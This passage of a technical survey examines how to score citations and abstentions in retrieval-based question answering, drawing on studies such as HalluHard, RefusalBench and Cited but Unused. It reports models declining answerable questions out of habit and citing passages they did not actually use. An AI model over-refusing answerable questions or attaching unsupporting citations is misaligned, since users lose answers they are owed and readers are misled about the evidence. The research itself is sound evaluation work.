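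Schreieder and colleagues found that 64 percent of the studies in their survey allow several citations per claim. They say it is an open question when several citations are better than one. The fixed penalty for each citation partly answers this, because it makes an extra citation worthwhile when its chance of supplying the evidence justifies the time needed to check it.

### When a citation makes a false answer look true

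The argument for a small penalty assumes that another citation supports the statement. "Ada Lund [2]" has no other citation, and the irrelevant one can mislead readers as well as waste their time. A reader who glances at Passage 2 will find Ada Lund's name next to the word "designed" and may not notice that the sentence is about the Tessel Bridge. Even readers who never open the passage may trust the answer more because it cites a source. Xu and colleagues raise this concern about partly supported statements, where a citation for one claim can make the rest seem more credible.

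F1 does not reflect this difference in harm. If an answer has two supported statements, each with one correct citation, adding a useless but harmless citation lowers F1 from 1 to 0.8. If an answer has one supported statement, correctly cited, and one unsupported statement with no citation, attaching an unrelated passage to the unsupported statement lowers F1 from 0.67 to 0.5. The misleading citation therefore causes a smaller drop (0.17) than the harmless one (0.2).

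A better rule would deduct c for an extra citation on a supported statement and a larger amount, d, for any citation on an unsupported one. The size of d depends on how readers behave. If they accept one in five uncited statements without checking but three in five cited ones, a citation triples the expected harm of a false statement, so d should be twice the penalty for the false statement itself.

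The penalty for an irrelevant citation must be added to the penalty for an unsupported answer. If the test penalised only the citation, a model could avoid the penalty by making the same unsupported claim without a citation. With both penalties, "Ada Lund [2]" scores below "Ada Lund", which scores below "the passages do not say".

### Citation support in recent models

HalluHard measures how often recent models cite a real source for a claim the source does not support. The models held three-turn conversations on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and had to cite sources for their factual claims. Some could search the web and others relied on memory, but none received passages, so the results do not measure how well models cite supplied passages.

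For the three subjects other than programming, a grader based on GPT-5-mini retrieved the cited sources, including the full text of papers where it could, and checked a sample of claims. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the content. On whether the source supported the content, the grader agreed with human annotators 87.9 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent.

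| Model | Wrong reference, research questions | Unsupported content, research questions | Claims that failed, average of the three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

Fan and colleagues emphasise averages of 30.2 percent for Claude and 38.2 percent for GPT-5.2 with search. These averages also include programming, where the grader looked for invented packages and functions and did not check citations. Leaving programming out widens the gap between the two models.

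Search nearly eliminated wrong references, but many claims were still not supported by the cited source. Checking only whether the source exists would miss most of these failures. Some occurred because the models could not open PDF files from search results, and many research papers are PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude did. A model given the passages in its prompt does not have this problem and should do better. Both models also have stronger successors.

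The failure rate is closest to 1 minus citation recall, but it covers only claims with a reference, so it does not penalise a model for leaving claims uncited. It also does not count extra citations that add nothing.

Xu and colleagues supplied ten passages for each question but tested older models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.949 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.926 when the automatic measure covered only statements with citations. Llama led by 0.909 to 0.898 when the measure also penalised missing citations. GPT-4o wrote slightly longer answers and left about 20 percent of its statements uncited, against 16 percent for Llama. Across the models tested, longer answers tended to have a larger share of uncited statements.

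On ALCE, *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. When a small add-on model chose the citations for the same responses, recall fell to 54.8 and precision rose to 65.9. F1 barely changed, from 59.7 to 59.8, although readers would have found fewer fully supported statements and fewer irrelevant citations.

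## How much text a citation covers and whether the model used it

A citation can point to a whole document, a paragraph or one sentence. A whole document is more likely to contain the support for a statement, but the reader has more to check. A single sentence takes seconds to read but may not support the statement on its own. Suppose a history says, "Work on the Orrin Bridge began in 1928. It opened three years later." Together, the two sentences entail that the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931, but the second sentence alone does not, because it contains neither the bridge's name nor the year.

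### Sentences, paragraphs or documents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, measured how much the size of the cited unit matters. They divided documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked models to cite the blocks. The models always saw the whole document, so only the block boundaries changed. They tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 585 English requests, many with very long documents.

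Citing a larger block covers more text, so to isolate the effect of block size, the researchers compared only statements with similar totals of cited sentences. Citation F1 was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences. It peaked at four to eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of text, and at 16 or 32 in the other four. For Llama 3.3 70B, with 8 to 15 sentences cited per statement, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. Block size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

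To keep recall independent of block size, a grader joined all the blocks cited for a statement and judged whether together they supported it fully, partly or not at all. The same eight sentences therefore get the same recall whether the model cites them separately or as one block. Precision has no such protection, because it is the share of cited blocks that contain anything relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and two of them together support the statement:

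| How the model cites the eight sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight single sentences | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One block of eight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reader gets the same text in both cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that precision is more lenient with larger blocks, but argue that this can't explain the peak because recall fell at the largest block size in 14 of the 16 combinations. The fall is good evidence that blocks can be too large, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from one sentence to eight is real.

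Matching the amount of cited text also means comparing different kinds of statements. A model that cites single sentences rarely cites eight or more for one statement, and when it does, the statement is probably hard to support. With blocks of eight, every citation reaches that total. The comparison for Llama is therefore between 339 unusual statements and 1,077 ordinary ones. A further experiment avoided this problem by choosing the best block size for each type of task on half the requests and scoring the other half without matching. F1 was still 16 to 30 percent higher than with single sentences, although precision was scored as leniently as before.

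Block size can also change how models rank. Among statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, GPT-OSS-120B came last of the four models with blocks of two sentences and first with blocks of 16. A citation score therefore means little unless the benchmark also reports the block size and how many sentences a reader would have to check. Wang and colleagues did not measure reading time, but when they graded 200 statements themselves, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences. With blocks of 16 or more, their effort went into finding the relevant part.

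### Marked spans and entailment

A grader can compare the cited text with a span that annotators marked as the evidence, or test whether the cited text entails the statement. Suppose annotators marked one sentence, and the model cites that sentence along with three irrelevant ones. One of the four cited sentences is marked, so overlap precision is 1/4. The citation includes the only marked sentence, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. The same citation passes an entailment test, because the extra sentences don't remove the support.

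| What the model cites for "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931" | Overlap F1 | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| The marked sentence, which states the fact in full | 1 | passes |
| That sentence and three irrelevant ones | 0.4 | passes |
| An unmarked sentence that states the same fact | 0 | passes |
| "It opened three years later", if annotators marked only that sentence | 1 | fails |

Unlike entailment, overlap accounts for the extra reading. But, like the FEVER score, it gives no credit for evidence the annotators didn't mark, and it also reproduces their mistakes when they mark too little.

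Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, estimated how often scoring citations by whether they match the marked evidence gives the wrong result. Their models received no passages and had to name documents from their training, so the figures apply only indirectly to supplied passages. In 7 percent of examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the marked one. In another 6.2 percent, it cited the marked document but gave a wrong answer. In the main results, a model of the same size had a citation precision of only 24.4 percent on this dataset, so an error of 7 points would be substantial. The documents were fictional, and each question was written for one of them. Mismatches would probably be more common for well-known facts, which appear in many documents.

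A test can combine the two methods by using entailment to decide whether the cited text supports the statement, then deducting a little for each unnecessary sentence.

### Correct answers with incomplete citations

Marked evidence works best when the test's designers know every document that an answer needs. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses datasets of this kind because entailment graders' accuracy can fall to about 50 percent in complex cases. Each question came with about 20 documents. In the paper's example, a user asks for the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Buchmann and Gurevych call it citation failure if a model gives the correct date but cites only the report, because the reader can't verify the whole answer from that citation.

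A wrong answer has no complete evidence to cite, so they measured recall only on questions that each model answered correctly. Recall here is the share of the necessary documents that the model cited:

| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Two to four needed (MuSiQue) | Fictional news (NeoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
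| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 49.1% | 61.4% |

When there was only one document to find, these models almost always cited it. When an answer took several steps, they tended to cite the document that contained the answer and leave out the documents needed for the earlier steps. They usually cited too few documents, and some of their citations were wrong.

Including wrong answers would have lowered GPT-5.2's recall on MuSiQue from 87.0 to 80.2 percent. Part of that difference may arise because the questions a model answers correctly are probably also easier to cite for. Measuring recall on correct answers alone is still useful to developers, because a model that finds the answer but omits a citation needs a different fix from one that misreads the documents.

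### Citations of shortened passages

Some systems shorten the passages before giving them to the model, so that it has less text to process. The model then cites the shortened text, and the score depends on whether the grader checks the citations against that text or the original. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) compared the two. RECOMP summarised the passages for 944 questions to about 8 percent of their length, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the summaries. Citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original sentences. For questions about research papers, it was 0.55 and 0.06.

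In one case the model answered that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary that gave the same number. The citation received full credit even though the summary had no link to an original sentence showing where the number came from.

RECOMP does not record which sentences it used, so Mody had to search for them. For each piece of summary, an entailment model checked the ten original sentences with the most similar wording and kept any sentence that entailed the piece on its own. If none did, any citation of that piece scored 0. The search found no such sentence for about three-fifths of the pieces. Some of these may have combined facts from several sentences, which the search could not detect.

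Mody warns that the same entailment model both selected the original sentences and scored the citations, so errors in the two steps may be related. The scores are also hard to reconcile. The search found a source for 41 percent of the pieces, and the summaries supported 86 percent of the citations. If citations are spread evenly over the pieces, at least 27 percent of citations should meet both conditions. In those cases, the original sentence entails the summary and the summary entails the answer, so the original should usually entail the answer too. Yet only 12 percent of citations passed when scored against the original sentences, which suggests that the entailment model's errors account for part of the gap.

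A different entailment model gave similar results on 100 of the questions, with 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the originals. The figure for the originals was 0.14 when that model also chose the original sentences. No person checked a sample, so the evidence for a large gap is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

Copying whole sentences and keeping their source numbers avoids the search. At about a quarter of the original length, the copied sentences gave a precision of 0.49 against the originals, close to the 0.51 for the full passages, but the answers contained only 26 percent of the expected facts, down from 34 percent.

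If the summaries are the supplied passages, a model that repeats an error from one has still done its task, as with the misprinted year. The score against the summaries therefore tests the model. Someone who wants to know whether a product's citations lead back to real evidence needs the score against the originals, which tests the whole system.

### Testing whether the model used the passage

A passage can support an answer that the model took from memory. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also influenced it. They tested Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, by copying a few words from its answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement, then asking again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was random, 57 percent if it was relevant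 but had not been cited before, and 55 percent if it had been cited for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. For relevant passages the model had not cited before, this happened with 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3 percent on a set of web texts. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

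The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. The test selected them for that reason, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate without the copied words is 100 percent. With the copied words, it is 79 to 90 percent, or 11 to 20 percent if only citations for the claim that supplied the words count.

These experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory, because a model could read the right passage and then cite another. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

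Changing the fact itself is a more direct test of the answer. Suppose a tester changes 1931 to 1957 throughout the passages about the Orrin Bridge. A model that replies "1957 [1]" has followed the passages, and one that replies "1931 [1]" has answered from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on six open models in *Cited but Unused*. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. The share was 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation.

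The rates depend on how the tester changes the fact. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5 percent when dates were moved by two to five years and 17.6 percent when they were moved by more than a century. An implausible date may prompt a model to use its memory when it would have followed a passage with a plausible one. In 140 cases, that model also gave both dates and objected to the source. These cases count as following the passages in the 13.3 percent rate, and leaving them out would raise it to 20 percent.

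Abbas and colleagues found that entailment checks could not tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or followed the passages. They attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with its remembered answer. That would defeat any test of support in ordinary use, but it can't explain the result in this experiment, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value. A competent entailment check should have rejected the claims from memory, so the failure reflects the checkers they used.

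Another approach is to remove one passage at a time and check whether the output changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that annotators had marked. Removing one of those two had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is only one example, and the results of removal are hard to interpret. If two passages both contain the answer, removing either may change nothing even though the model used both. The answer may also stay the same because the model can answer from memory. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the effect of removing passages only weakly indicated which claims came from memory.

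### Whether a score should demand use

Citations exist so that readers can check answers, which is a reason to require only that the cited text support the answer, not that the model used it. Buchmann and Gurevych require a model to cite the relevant documents even if it could answer from memory. On MuSiQue, models cited more of the necessary documents when the material had probably been in their training data, so memory does not always make citations worse. A grader can also check directly whether the cited text supports a response. Testing whether the model used that text takes further runs with altered passages, and could give identical responses from two models different marks.

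Wallat and colleagues argue for measuring whether a model used the text it cites, because it can be hard to judge whether a complex legal or medical document supports an answer. Readers of such documents may trust an answer because they believe the model worked it out from the cited text. Measuring use also helps predict whether a model will follow new evidence, such as a revised guideline.

For a single answer, it is better to require that the cited text support the answer than that the model used the text, because readers need support and graders can check it. A benchmark can still detect reliance on memory by making small, plausible changes to known facts in some passages. An answer from memory then contradicts the passages and fails the ordinary support test. A reply such as "The passages say 1957, although I recall 1931" should still pass, because it labels what came from memory.

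## Which questions a model declines: calibration or evasion

A model's score can rise when it starts declining questions, even if it has no idea which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. The error penalty L is 3, so the correctness threshold t is 0.75. The score then depends on what the model declines:

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score |
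|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | −20 |
| Declines 30 at random (average result) | 49 | 21 | −14 |
| Declines 30, of which 24 would have been wrong | 64 | 6 | +46 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evasion here means declining a question regardless of how likely the model is to answer it correctly. Declining at random gains 6 points because the model's average answer loses points at this penalty. Declining well-chosen questions gains another 60, and only those 60 points are evidence that the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Always abstaining doesn't require this ability, but it still scores higher than both answering everything and declining at random.

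### Fewer answers or better ones

The scores in the table follow from an identity:

mean score = coverage × (selective accuracy − t)/(1 − t).

If selective accuracy is a, each answer earns a − L(1 − a) on average. With L = t/(1 − t), this equals (a − t)/(1 − t). The model that declines well has a coverage of 0.7 and a selective accuracy of 64/70, or 0.914, so it earns 0.46 points per question.

Random abstention reduces coverage but leaves selective accuracy at 0.7 on average, so it can bring a negative score closer to 0 but can't make it positive. If a model is right less often than t when forced to answer every question, but scores well above 0 when allowed to abstain, it must be choosing its questions with some skill. If its forced answers are right more often than t, random abstention lowers the score, so any rise is a sign of skill.

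A fair comparison holds coverage fixed. At 70 percent coverage, random abstention scores −14 on average and perfect abstention scores +70, so the model that scored +46 is 71 percent of the way from random to perfect. Luck also matters in a small test. Withholding a wrong answer instead of a right one raises the score by 4 points, and declining 30 questions at random will give a score between −30 and +2 more than 95 percent of the time. A score of −2 after declining 30 questions is therefore not good evidence that a model is skilled at choosing which ones to decline.

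### Asking for the withheld answers

The most direct check is to ask the declined questions again without allowing abstention. If a share f of the forced answers is correct, declining n questions changes the total score by n(t − f)/(1 − t). Abstaining raises the score on average when f is below t.

Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, which has no passages, allow a rough estimate of f. If the model's original answers stayed the same when the prompt told it to guess, it got about 9 percent of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43 percent of those it had originally answered. It was therefore much less likely to be right on the questions it had declined, although most of its original answers were also wrong.

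Small models given passages were worse at choosing which questions to decline. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions with passages that contained the answers. Telling the models to abstain if the context was insufficient cut the share they answered from 91.7 to 79.3 percent. Of the 378 answers they withdrew, 54.2 percent had been wrong, compared with about 43 percent of all their earlier answers, so they chose only a little better than chance. Withdrawing those answers raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.85 times the credit for a correct one. Withdrawing answers at random would raise it only above about 1.3 times. The test required an exact match with the reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable.

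Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that models decline questions they can answer. In the current version of the paper, they test DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the premises always determine whether the conclusion is true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. After they removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66 percent of the problems they had declined.

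Ling and colleagues call this a bias and not an inability, because the models' answers were right more often than guessing, which would be right only half the time. Whether the models should answer still depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. At L = 1, answering would gain an average of 0.32 points per problem, but at L = 3 it would lose 0.36, and the models would be right to decline. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew the answers to about a third of the problems.

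The models chose a meaningless third option, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", nearly as often as they chose "Unknown", which is a stronger sign of habit. One model explained that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Still, the models chose "Unknown" far more often on problems that the premises left open than on problems that the premises settled, so they could tell the two apart but were too ready to decline. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

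When the task confines the model to the passages, a forced answer that is true, such as "Karl Brandt", may still come from memory. A tester should therefore use forced answers to judge abstentions only on questions the passages can answer, or count a forced answer as right only if the passages support it.

### Error at every level of coverage

If a model also states its confidence in each forced answer, a tester can measure its error rate at any coverage. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the share of the top few that are wrong, then repeats this with more answers each time. Plotting error against coverage gives a curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the area under this curve, known as AURC, as the mean selective error over evenly spaced levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the model with 70 right answers in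 100, uninformative confidence would give a flat curve on average and an area of about 0.30.

AURC can prefer a system that is worse both at answering and at ranking its answers, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and rank their answers by confidence, with rank 1 the most confident:

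| | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, wrong at ranks 1, 9 and 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.115 |
| System Y, wrong at ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.170 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. System X has better accuracy and AUROC than Y but worse AURC. X's single confident mistake makes its selective error 100 percent when it answers only one question, and still raises that error considerably while coverage is low.

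In one of Traub and colleagues' comparisons of image classifiers, a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images reversed the order of two methods. Wrong labels for whether a passage answers a question could distort a question-answering test in the same way.

Traub and colleagues' alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of errors by all the questions, including those the system declines. With acc for accuracy on all the forced answers, it equals

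AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. At any coverage, the mean penalty score is coverage minus (1 + L) times the share of all questions answered wrongly, so its average over every coverage from 0 to 1 is ½ − (1 + L) × AUGRC. At L = 3, System X averages +0.04 and System Y −0.18. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence measures on five of six image datasets.

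AUROC ignores accuracy, so a model that is nearly always wrong can still score 1 if its few right answers have the highest confidence. AUROC can also be computed from abstentions, without stated confidence, as the average of the share of right answers that the model gave and the share of wrong answers that it withheld. For the model that declined well, these shares are 64/70 and 24/30, which average 0.86.

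These ranking measures don't show whether the model stops answering at the right level of confidence. Subtracting 30 points from every stated confidence leaves the ranking unchanged but would make the model decline far more often. Conversely, a model that is 70 percent confident in every answer, and right 70 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. At t = 0.75 it should decline every question. Always abstaining can therefore be the calibrated policy for a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

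### False and missed abstentions

A model's false abstention rate is the percentage of answerable questions it declines, and its missed abstention rate is the percentage of unanswerable questions it answers. These rates are 100 and 0 percent for a model that always abstains, 0 and 100 percent for one that always answers, and 40 and 60 percent for one that declines 40 percent of questions at random. Each pair adds up to 100 percent, so a sum well below that indicates that a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

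A test can miss many false abstentions because of how it defines them. Setiawan counted an abstention as false only if the model had answered the same question correctly when given full evidence and a prompt containing the abstention rule. The false abstention rate with that prompt and full evidence therefore had to be 0, even though adding the rule had reduced the number of correct answers by about 173.

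The share of abstentions that are correct depends on the mix of questions, so it can't replace separate abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a model declines 90 percent of unanswerable questions and 30 percent of answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, 75 percent of its abstentions are correct. If only a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, that share falls to 25 percent, even though the model behaves the same way.

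### RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models decline for the right reason. They started with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a single source text, and 100 from GaRAGe, each with ten passages. Leading models could answer all of them. Four models then rewrote the questions or passages using 176 methods of damaging them, in six categories:

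| Category | Example of the damage |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text no longer names the chief executive |
| False premise | The question asks about a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two people's salaries |
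| Opinion instead of fact | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

Each category has three intensities. The model should still answer at low intensity, but at medium and high intensity it should decline and choose the code that matches the reason. All four models had to approve each item, which left 1,600 items based on Natural Questions and 1,506 based on GaRAGe. An expert checked 180 items from each set and accepted 93.1 percent of those based on Natural Questions and 88.3 percent of those based on GaRAGe.

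On the single-document set, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score for declining for the right reason, at 73.0 percent. On the multi-document set it scored only 36.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4 percent. These figures combine detecting a problem with identifying it. On the single-document set, GPT-4o usually detected a problem but chose the right reason for only 54.1 percent of its correct abstentions.

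GPT-4o also answered only 4.3 percent of the items it should have declined there, but it declined 62.8 percent of the answerable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 17.8 percent of the answerable items and answered 21.5 percent of those it should have declined. Its two error rates add up to 39 percent, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4o, so it was much better at telling answerable items from unanswerable ones.

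Muhamed and colleagues also report an F1 score for detecting when to decline, but it doesn't show this difference. About two-thirds of the items should be declined, so a program that always declined would score 0.80. Based on their error rates, GPT-4o and o4-mini would both score about 0.84. An appendix gives a lower rate of declining unanswerable items for GPT-4o, 88.4 percent, which would reduce its score to 0.80, the same as the program's.

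The false abstention rates may reflect sensitivity to small flaws rather than a habit of declining ordinary questions, because the "answerable" items are lightly damaged. GPT-4o declined only 4.8 percent of answerable questions when given Joren and colleagues' ordinary passages. RefusalBench also gives models explicit codes for declining, and Ling and colleagues' results suggest that offering such an option can increase abstention.

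Across models, the false and missed abstention rates had a correlation of −0.78 on the single-document set, so models with a low rate of one error often had a high rate of the other. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that a model must be either too cautious or not cautious enough. But the correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that one model can't reduce both errors.

The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence in every response and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct responses. The error ranged from 0.406 to 0.580 on answers and from 0.226 to 0.519 on abstentions. The models chose the highest confidence level, which counts as 95 percent, for 73 to 99 percent of their responses. Because stated confidence varied so little, calibration error is close to 95 percent minus accuracy. GPT-4.1's most confident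 responses were right 40.6 percent of the time, a gap of 0.544, and its overall error was 0.546. The lower error on abstentions therefore mostly means that the models' abstentions were right more often than their answers.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the trade-off persists in newer ones. *Twin Worlds* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when to abstain, tested several such methods with GPT-5.1. Of these, Sufficient Context abstained most often on FaithEval, where every question is unanswerable, but it also declined 49.6 percent of the questions in MIRAGE, which are all answerable.

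### The same question with and without the evidence

Supplied passages make possible a test that questions from memory do not allow. A tester can ask the same question twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and compare the responses:

| With the evidence | Without the evidence | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Abstains | The model's decision depends on the evidence |
| Abstains | Abstains | The model declines out of habit or can't interpret the evidence |
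| Answers | Answers | The model relies on memory, guesses or finds a remaining clue |
| Abstains | Answers | The passage conflicts with the model's memory, or the passage confuses it |

The answerable and unanswerable versions of a question should be as alike as possible. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which tests models on language puzzles, makes each unsolvable puzzle by deleting a single example from a solvable one. If the two versions also differed in topic or length, a model might be responding to that difference rather than to the missing information.

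Scorers also have to count each question's two results, with and without the evidence, as a pair. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions with the evidence and declines 70 percent without it. It might do both on as many as 70 percent of the questions or as few as 40 percent. At 40 percent, it answers another 30 percent with or without the evidence and declines the remaining 30 percent either way.

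Recent models do very well on an easy version of this test. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models short documents in which "REDACTED" replaced one value, then asked for that value. The models included Claude 5 Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4. Across 3,624 pairs, they abstained or hedged in 96.6 percent of cases when the value was missing, answered correctly in 99.2 percent when it was restored, and did both in 95.8 percent of pairs. This rules out a general habit of declining on these documents, but the "REDACTED" marker showed the models exactly where information was missing.

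Gaps in ordinary passages are harder to notice. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested whether models abstain when asked which disease a drug treats if the page names only a broader group of diseases. For example, lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, but a page might mention only hyperlipidemia. The models chose among five diseases and "not enough information to tell". For 130 questions, the researchers took a page that named the disease and either replaced the name with that of the broader group or deleted the sentences containing it. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the name was replaced than when the sentences were deleted, although neither version gave enough information to answer.

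An instruction to decline when a page names only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction made the models more cautious in general and only slightly better at recognizing when the disease was not named. Their confidence was also a poorer guide on the vague pages, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72 across all the models tested, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on pages that named the disease.

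Abstention also depends on what the tester substitutes for the evidence. In another experiment by Rayeed and colleagues, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its group raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page, while a page that named only the group raised it by 14.7 points. On legal questions, Franzone and colleagues found that four models correctly declined 81.9 percent of the time when the supporting passage was missing. Off-topic replacements rarely misled the models, but similar-looking passages on the same topic did.

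Some models answer even when the evidence is missing. *SELD* (2026), a study of shortened passages, looked at multi-step questions that models had answered correctly with full evidence. After the evidence was removed, the models gave the same correct answer to 18.3 to 22.4 percent of the questions that still received a usable response. Memory is a likely explanation, though a lucky guess or a remaining clue could produce the same result.

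Setiawan deliberately produced the opposite pattern with a safeguard that made a model abstain if its answer from the passages disagreed with a confident answer from memory. The safeguard cut the answer rate on misleading passages from 41.6 to 13.3 percent, but it also cut the rate on questions with full and accurate evidence from 79.3 to 33.4 percent. It also addresses a different problem from faithfulness to the passages. Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, but about 60 percent of those answers repeated the false name planted in the passage. Such an answer can be supported in a task confined to the passages.

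### Silent passages and difficult ones

A model may decline a question because the passages don't contain the answer, or because it has low confidence in its interpretation of them. Suppose a passage includes the sentence "Lund and Brandt designed the Tessel and Orrin bridges respectively." A model that declines to name the Orrin Bridge's designer may have missed this sentence, or it may have found it but have low confidence about which person designed which bridge.

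If the passages don't contain the answer, declining is the right choice whenever the test penalises unsupported answers, however small the penalty. If the model is unsure of its reading, the right choice depends on whether its chance of giving a supported answer exceeds t. A tester can separate the cases by asking the model to quote the most relevant sentence, or by rewriting that sentence more plainly. If the model declines with the original wording but answers correctly when the passage says "Brandt designed the Orrin Bridge and Lund designed the Tessel Bridge", the wording was probably the obstacle. If it still declines, habit becomes a more likely explanation.

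The reason a model gives for declining is weaker evidence. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had declined logic problems whose premises determined the answer, their answers attributed it to the problem rather than to their own ability in 94.6 to 100 percent of cases. Abstention rose with the number of reasoning steps, which suggests that difficulty contributed, but the abstention rate could exceed 20 percent even on problems that needed only one to three steps. In RefusalBench, models often gave "missing information" as a catch-all reason, even when the passages were ambiguous or contradicted each other.

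### Confidence stated with an abstention

Suppose a model replies "the passages do not say" and adds "95 percent confident". The number could be the probability that declining is right, or the probability that an answer the model withheld is correct and supported by the passages. If the passages do not contain the answer, the Brier penalty, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), is 0.0025 under the first reading and 0.9025 under the second.

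Şenol and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling models to report a confidence of 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, whenever they gave no factual answer. Depending on the model, they did so in 6.9 to 79.6 percent of their abstentions, with a median of 35.6 percent. In their other abstentions, 11 of the 14 models mostly reported 1 as a kind of flag. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 to 0.98, which the researchers think express confidence in the decision to abstain.

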